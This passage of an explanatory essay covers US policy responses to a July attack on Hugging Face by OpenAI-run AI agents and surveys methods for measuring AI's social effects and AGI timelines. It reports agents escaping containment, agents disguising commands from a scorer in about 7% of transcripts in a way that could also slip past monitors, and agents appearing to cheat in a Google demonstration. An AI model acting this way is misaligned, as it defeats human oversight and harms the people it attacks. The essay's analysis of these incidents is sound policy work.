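- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the administration already does.
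- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models do to outsiders without instruction.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the July attack, because the agents ran on a model that only OpenAI used. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would apply from late 2028. None of the three bills had passed by early December, so the new federal measures responding to the attack were still promises, inquiries or proposals. Congress often takes years to pass a major law, and the attack had happened less than five months earlier.

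### Public opinion before and after

Americans were already worried about AI before the attack. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried, seven points more than two years earlier. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, also taken before the attack, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September, after the attack, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

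The polls asked different questions, so their similar percentages don't show whether opinion stayed the same or jumped in July. To measure a jump, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after the attack.

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined the two issues, so some of these voters may have been angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills and never have heard of Hugging Face.

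The election may affect policy more than the attack did, because its winners want to regulate AI and will control which bills reach a vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress. Both groups can use the attack as an example.

### Why some accidents change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argued that policy tends to change when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, and that the opportunity often passes quickly. People who already have a proposal therefore use the event to promote it. This would explain how a kill-switch bill could appear within two days, and why it fitted the attack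 badly.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that similar amounts of damage could have very different political effects. Earthquakes led to more sustained work on prevention than hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised themselves to argue for it. AI safety researchers may have played a similar part after the July attack, since METR and Redwood were able to send investigators within weeks.

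Like the attack, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 frightened people without killing anyone at the time. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Much the same thing had happened at an Ohio reactor 18 months earlier, but an engineer's warning about it never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Similarly, some people at OpenAI knew about the message board, but the information did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

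After the accident, regulators changed the rules for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. Before the end of the year, plant owners also set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI companies have a similar incentive to care about one another's safety, and the White House accord relies on that incentive.

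However, the United States already had a nuclear regulator in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order plant owners to change their equipment and procedures without waiting for a new law, and it could shut down a plant whose owner refused. No federal agency has comparable powers over AI testing, though the three bills would create them. Without such a regulator, voluntary inspection has less force, because a company that ignores its auditor risks little more than bad publicity.

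Three Mile Island also gets credit for starting a decline in nuclear construction that it only deepened. By the time of the accident in 1979, American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

### Habituation, blame and more AI

People may get used to such incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face shocked people partly because it was new, and METR's list already had dozens of other cases. If laboratories disclose an escape every month, newspapers may give the tenth only a paragraph unless it causes serious harm. More incident reporting, which nearly every proposal includes, could speed this up.

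But repeated incidents can also strengthen the case for regulating the industry, because the same problem at three companies is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a single escape. After Anthropic disclosed its three breaches, Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI safety could not depend on "the honor system" and called for hearings.

Some people may conclude that only OpenAI has a problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack and called it "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major laboratory had found.

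Each has a point. OpenAI missed its own warning signs and restarted the tests, and a court may reasonably hold it responsible. But replacing its managers would not fix the agents at other companies. Stronger security controls may not be enough either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with such controls as agents become more capable.

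The attack has also become an argument for using more AI. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that safety restrictions on closed models blocked his team from using them to analyse the break-in. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the team had to switch to an open-weight model that it could run and adapt itself. Companies that hear about this may well decide to buy more AI or oppose limits on open-weight models. Some senators at the September hearing also worried that slowing down would let China take the lead.

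OpenAI is also using more AI to monitor its agents, with models that read the agents' notes and raise an alarm. This is sensible because people could not read tens of thousands of transcripts quickly enough. But Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had disguised at least one command as another. The changes were small and meant for the scorer, but a monitor that relied on the same records could also have missed those commands.

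## Telling the effects apart

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' notes, which left little doubt that AI carried it out. Evidence about the other cases is rarely that direct. An army that strikes faster may have better software or just more missiles, and a rise in reported data thefts may come from better hackers or from victims who have started to look for thefts. To learn what weak AI has changed, researchers need evidence that would be different if weak AI had not been used.

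| Effect | What one would observe if AI caused it | What else could produce it | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | The side with the AI system strikes faster, loses less or grows richer than a similar rival | More weapons, money or allies, or a weaker opponent | Results of units or firms with and without the system, in the same months and with the same other equipment |
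| Clearer view of AI risk | After an incident, more voters call AI a danger, and governments or companies act | An election, a bill already in draft, or a new model released the same month | The same poll question shortly before and after the incident, and the text of earlier drafts |
| Misuse | More attacks succeed, or less skilled people carry them out | More attackers, better tools without AI, or victims who report more | A randomised trial of novices with and without a model, and attacks per user |
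| Conflict | Crises become more frequent or escalate faster | Border disputes, new missiles or new leaders | The same simulated crisis for officials with and without the system, and records of what leaders knew when they decided |

Conflict is the hardest of these to study. Serious crises between nuclear powers are rare, and governments often keep the records secret for decades.

### Comparison with a counterfactual

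The most direct approach is to estimate what would have happened without AI and compare it with what did happen. For a system like Maven, an air force could give two targeting teams the same week of old intelligence and let only one use the software. The difference in how many sound targets they prepare would measure the software's contribution to the staff work.

The software's contribution to the war may be smaller than its effect on the number of targets a team prepares. Suppose the air force can strike 400 targets a day. If the team without the software prepares 500 a day and the team with it prepares 2,000, the software adds no strikes, because the aircraft couldn't strike even the 500. If the team without it prepares only 250, the software adds 150 strikes a day.

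The baseline for the comparison should also be a hacker who already has ordinary software tools, so a language model's uplift is only what it adds beyond them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that such software has long been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and anyone can download one.

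Researchers who can't run an experiment sometimes extend an old trend to estimate what would have happened without AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* does this for protein structure prediction. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, biologists would have needed until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, a narrow AI system that predicts protein structures almost as well as a laboratory can measure them. The paper makes a similar estimate for a weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as older methods. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, the older methods would not have run that fast until 2045.

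These dates assume that nobody would have found another good method in the meantime, which is impossible to check. They are also estimates of what would have happened in science without AlphaFold, and don't show how much it has changed any country's military strength.

An effect can also be absent for several reasons. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that America's AI processors could generate several times as much text in a day as all existing books contain. But they thought this output had not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had worked out how to use them. To find out which, a ministry could give one office a better model and reorganise a similar office around the old one. If only the reorganised office improved, the ministry would know it had been using the old model badly.

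### Randomised uplift trials

People who choose to use AI may be more motivated or skilled than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. A randomised trial avoids this by giving people the AI at random, as Hong's team did with novices in a biology laboratory. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other ways, and a difference in results probably comes from the AI.

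How large they need to be depends on how often people succeed. If a share $p_1$ of people succeed without AI and $p_2$ with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 7.84 comes from the common standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, about 80 people per group are enough. If it raises success from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 430 per group, even though AI has doubled the success rate in both cases. Novices seldom succeed at the most dangerous tasks, so small trials are least informative about those tasks. At the biology trial's cost per person, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost about $11 million.

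A trial can also understate AI's effect if people in the group without AI secretly use it. If a fifth of them do, the measured difference shrinks by about a fifth.

Even a perfect trial covers only part of the path from a new model to a change in society. *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk Narayanan gave at the World Bank, divides that path into new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation. He warns that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful. An uplift trial can show that, but not how many people will use the product or how their employers and opponents will react. Nobody can assign wars at random, but an army could decide by lot which units get a new system first. It would learn more that way than by giving the system to its best units.

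### Before and after a model's release

When researchers can't run a trial, they can compare the months before and after a model's release, using a group that the release didn't affect to estimate what would have happened without it. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

Suppose a new model is very good at attacking one brand of web server and useless against a rival brand. In the three months before its release, hackers break into 100 companies that use the first brand and 50 that use the rival. In the three months after, they break into 160 and 60. If both numbers would otherwise have grown by the same amount, the estimated effect is

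$$(160-100)-(60-50)=50$$

But without the model, break-ins may grow by the same percentage in both groups. Break-ins at the rival's customers rose by 20%, and the same growth would have taken the first group from 100 to 120, so the estimated effect is 40. Data from earlier years can show which assumption fits better, though an old pattern may not continue.

The comparison group may also be affected. If hackers stop attacking the rival brand because the other has become easier to attack, break-ins at the rival's customers fall, which makes the model's effect look larger than it is.

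The release date can also mislead, because wide use may come much later. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason for longer before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to switch between models automatically. Researchers who looked for effects on ordinary users right after the first thinking model came out would have found almost none, and might have concluded that the ability didn't matter.

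Attackers can move faster because they don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A three-month comparison may therefore be long enough to detect misuse, while a comparison of productivity may need years. Over years, recessions, elections and newer models also affect the results.

### Incidents per unit of use

Suppose people use AI agents for a million hours in one year and report ten serious incidents. The next year, they use agents for four million hours and report 20. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has halved:

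$$\frac{10}{1\text{ million hours}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{20}{4\text{ million hours}}=\frac{5}{1\text{ million hours}}$$

A newspaper could report that incidents have doubled while the industry reports that agents have become twice as safe per hour, and both could be accurate. The total number of incidents matters more to a hospital treating the victims or a government deciding how much to spend on defence, while the hourly rate matters more to someone deciding whether a new model is safer than the old one.

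But a falling rate doesn't always mean the technology has improved. Suppose that in the first year 100,000 of the million hours were risky and caused all ten incidents. In the second year, 200,000 of the four million hours were risky and caused all 20. Risky use was as dangerous as before, at one incident per 10,000 hours. The overall rate fell only because harmless use grew faster than risky use.

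A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that the figure includes doctors who use it to dictate notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The number of errors per doctor who uses AI would therefore be a poor measure of how dangerous AI diagnosis is.

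A count of wrongful strikes per target would need a similar breakdown, because a radar station in a desert is much easier to strike safely than an office in a city.

### How far one observation should change a belief

The American military struck many targets quickly in the Iran war, but it had also struck quickly before it had AI software. By Bayes' rule, a fast campaign should make someone more confident that AI made a large difference only to the extent that such speed was more likely if it did than if it didn't.

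Say that AI "mattered" if it let the military strike at least a quarter more targets than it otherwise would have. Suppose that a high tempo is 90% likely if AI mattered and 60% likely if it didn't, and that an analyst starts out thinking that both are equally likely. After observing a high tempo, the analyst should think

$$P(\text{AI mattered}\mid\text{high tempo})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}=0.6$$

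In 100 imagined campaigns, AI matters in 50, and 45 of those are fast. It doesn't matter in the other 50, but 30 of those are also fast. AI therefore matters in 45 of the 75 fast campaigns, so learning that a campaign was fast raises the probability that AI mattered only from 50% to 60%.

The analyst needs evidence that would be surprising without AI. More days of fast strikes would not help much, because whatever made the first day fast probably made the second day fast too. Suppose the analyst finds staff logs of sound target lists completed in minutes. Such logs are 80% likely if AI mattered and 10% likely if it didn't. They would exist for 36 of the 45 fast campaigns in which AI mattered and for three of the other 30, so the probability that AI mattered rises to 36 in 39, or 92%.

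The 90% and 60% are judgements. If the analyst thinks a large air force would have managed a high tempo 80% of the time without AI, the probability rises only from 50% to 53%. Writing the numbers down helps people who disagree see whether they disagree about the software or about what the air force could already do.

### Secrecy and selective disclosure

Armies rarely publish staff logs, and they have even more reason to hide a new weapon. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* reported no known AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warned that the lack of public disclosure "should not provide comfort", because other countries would keep such a discovery secret.

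The lack of public reports is more reassuring when a discovery would be hard to hide. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some government has made one. If the public would have heard about it only one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If the public would have heard eight times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. The first assumption fits a new algorithm for breaking codes, while the second is much closer for thousands of new underwater drones. The paper comes from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which has an interest in the more worrying answer because the paper calls for national laboratories to search for such threats on a large scale.

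Organizations other than governments can also hide their use of AI. The same paper cites Swiss researchers who secretly used AI to change people's opinions online as part of a study. The study caused an outcry when it became public, but a well-funded group with worse intentions could have done the same without telling anyone.

Companies have the opposite incentive when AI succeeds. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had not defined what would count as human help. It had also rerun the task after agents in an earlier attempt appeared to cheat. Google did not release the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied an existing system. The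 group still thought the demonstration added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

Judging how reliable AI agents are requires knowing how many tasks they attempted as well as what they achieved. If a company gives its agents ten different tasks, each with a 20% chance of success, they have an 89% chance of completing at least one. People who hear only about the successes may think the agents are far more reliable than they are.

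Failures and break-ins tend to go unreported because developers fear lawsuits and victims don't want their customers to know. California has claimed that OpenAI publicly reported only 27 of more than 80 incidents.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies largely on news reports that people submit. The number of incidents it lists can therefore rise because AI causes more harm, because journalists take more interest, or because more people submit reports. This makes the database more useful for learning how AI systems fail than for measuring how often they fail.

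Comparing two separate lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a government register contains 60 incidents, a database of news reports contains 50, and 20 appear on both. The news database then contains a third of the register's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, its 50 incidents are a third of about 150. The two lists contain 90 different incidents, so about 60 are missing from both.

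Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If journalists find most of their stories in the government register, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Incidents that everyone involved wants to hide will also be missing from both lists more often than the method assumes.

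Aviation has a better source in the confidential reports that American pilots can make to NASA about their own mistakes. Reporting protects them from penalties for most unintentional violations. A similar system for AI engineers might have revealed OpenAI's message board in May, although it would also have let the company avoid some of the blame.

### How long the interval might be

A change in who holds power matters less in the long run if it disappears before general AI arrives. How likely that is depends partly on when general AI arrives.

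In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's median date for "strong AGI", which is close to the strict definition of a general system, was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Those dates are roughly three to nine years after the end of 2026.

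A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened, so even Kokotajlo thought it might well take longer. When the three men published the scenario in April 2025, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Seven months later, those dates had moved two to four years further out. A forecast that can change so quickly is a weak basis for planning around a particular date.

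*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on what AI strategists should study first, uses a different interval, which ends soon after AI has increased humanity's capacity for research on AI strategy a hundredfold. The essay's guess is that this will take about five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for general systems, but they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI.

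Despite this, the five agreed that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs. They also agreed that AI would mostly remain a tool, unable to work alone for long, until strong AGI arrives. The claim that it couldn't work alone for long now looks wrong. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra typically worked for more than 40 hours to complete AISI's hardest cyberattack test, though this was only one kind of task on a simulated network.

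Forecasts of what AI can do have sometimes been much better than forecasts of its effects on society. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged. This is a reason to trust a forecast of when AI will gain a new ability somewhat more than a forecast of who will benefit from it.

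### What would still be in place

A short interval leaves less time for a technology to spread. At the pace the Census Bureau measured, a little under half of American firms would use AI after four years and about three-quarters after nine. Some organisations will hardly change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

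But a short interval also leaves less time for anyone to undo a change. Suppose one advantage loses half its size every year, because rivals copy it, and another loses half every ten years:

| General systems arrive after | Left of an advantage that halves every year | Left of one that halves every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6% | 76% |
| 9 years | 0.2% | 54% |
| 50 years | almost nothing | 3% |

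An advantage in drone guidance or AI models fades quickly, since rivals have tended to match both within a year or two. The effects of a larger nuclear arsenal fade slowly because missiles and submarines stay in service for decades. Mineral refineries also keep running long after the dispute that led a government to fund them has ended. A surveillance system is easy to switch off, but the officials who could do so usually benefit from it.

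Some changes are permanent, such as deaths from an epidemic or a nuclear strike. Some advantages may also grow over time, for example if a company uses its profits from today's models to buy the chips for the next ones.

Past technologies have had both temporary and lasting effects. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms and website attacks briefly gave attackers a huge advantage, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better browsers, patching and payments for people who reported flaws then removed much of that advantage. The American government also restricted encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, but courts and later administrations lifted those restrictions. After the invention of dynamite, by contrast, a wave of terrorist attacks helped expand government surveillance, which outlasted the attacks.

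### Whether early changes would still matter

Some people expect general systems to arrive in a world much like the present one. When a reader raised this objection to his 2020 list, Kokotajlo conceded that he might have generalised too confidently from the people he had talked to. The objection is strong if the interval before general systems arrive is only four years, because most four-year periods leave the same countries and companies in charge. But the strategic situation can change even when daily life does not. Two countries acquired atomic bombs between 1940 and 1950, a decade in which most people's kitchens changed little.

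*Which questions can’t we punt?* criticises plans that put a superintelligence into a world otherwise like ours. It assumes that AI progress will be at least partly continuous, so small transformations will tend to come before large ones of the same kind. The assumption is reasonable, but AI's abilities could improve in small steps and still change very little until the last step.

Another view is that early changes will happen but will matter little once general systems arrive. Pruet and colleagues give the example of undersea sensing. If AI made it improve ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines would then face sensors some 50 years more advanced than those its designers expected at the end of its life. Any earlier gains from weak AI in sonar analysis would hardly matter by comparison. They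 offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that money, factories and physics would not prevent such fast progress.

Whether general systems would erase an earlier advantage depends on how they change each side's power. Suppose one country has 20 units of power and its rival has 10. If general systems give each country another 1,000 units, they have 1,020 and 1,010, so the earlier advantage hardly matters. If general systems multiply each country's power by 100, the first country still has twice as much. If only the first country gets them, its small early lead may have decided the outcome.

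The last possibility is the main reason to think that early changes will determine who controls general systems. These systems will probably need huge numbers of chips, and a few American companies already own most of the computing power. A state that has taken over its AI industry, or lost its access to chips, may have no time to change course. *Which questions can't we punt?* also suggests that early alliances, and ideas that people come to take seriously, could persist well into the period of general AI. It therefore raises the question of which early actions are hard to reverse, but leaves it open.

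The argument is weaker if rivals can copy a general system as quickly as they now copy weaker models. Kapoor and Narayanan think other states can match the leading models within months because the methods are widely known. But computing power is harder to copy than a model, so early control of chips could matter even if the models spread freely.

The two men also worry about early decisions. Governments that try to keep dangerous models from spreading may first restrict open-weight models, then require approval for every release, and finally limit where researchers can work. These powers would be hard to give up, and whoever held them would control later systems.

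### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a powerful technology that, like electricity or the internet, spreads through society over decades. They reject the idea of an interval that ends when a general system appears. New abilities must first become products, then people must learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws must change. Benefits and harms come mostly from use, so people have many chances to influence them. In their view, a faster or more intelligent model doesn't remove external obstacles, such as regulation or the need to learn from real-world experience.

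On this view, whether an AI is general depends on its surroundings as well as its design, and people may not be able to tell that someone has built AGI, even afterwards. The changes caused by weak AI would then be the beginning of AI's main effect on society. Whether they last until general systems arrive would be a less interesting question, because there may be no clear point of arrival.

The economic evidence so far fits this view fairly well, since few firms use AI deeply and speeding up tasks has not raised output by as much. The view fits misuse less well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers can skip the slow parts of adoption, so they argue instead that society can build up its defences. They want more screening of DNA orders and more help for hospitals, schools and power companies to find flaws in their own systems. They admit that the American government has been slow on both.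 Their theory depends on people using their many chances to intervene, so it gives little reassurance if the government stays slow.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, starting with the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. But the *AI 2027* group broadly accepts that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal. The two sides disagree much less about what weak AI will do in the next few years than about how soon stronger AI could replace it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

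Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks sound so far, since Pruet and colleagues describe AI forecasts as about as accurate as those of experts. The persuasion prediction is less secure. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, AI increased donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because giving 21 pence to charity is hardly against one's interests, but it shows that AI has already beaten trained people at a milder kind of persuasion.

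They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. Both camps have been working on measurements that would show early which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become able to change a particular field. Researchers could then measure how long that field takes to change. Delays of many years in one field after another would support the normal-technology view, while delays of only months in fields with strict rules and cautious professionals, such as medicine, would seriously weaken it.
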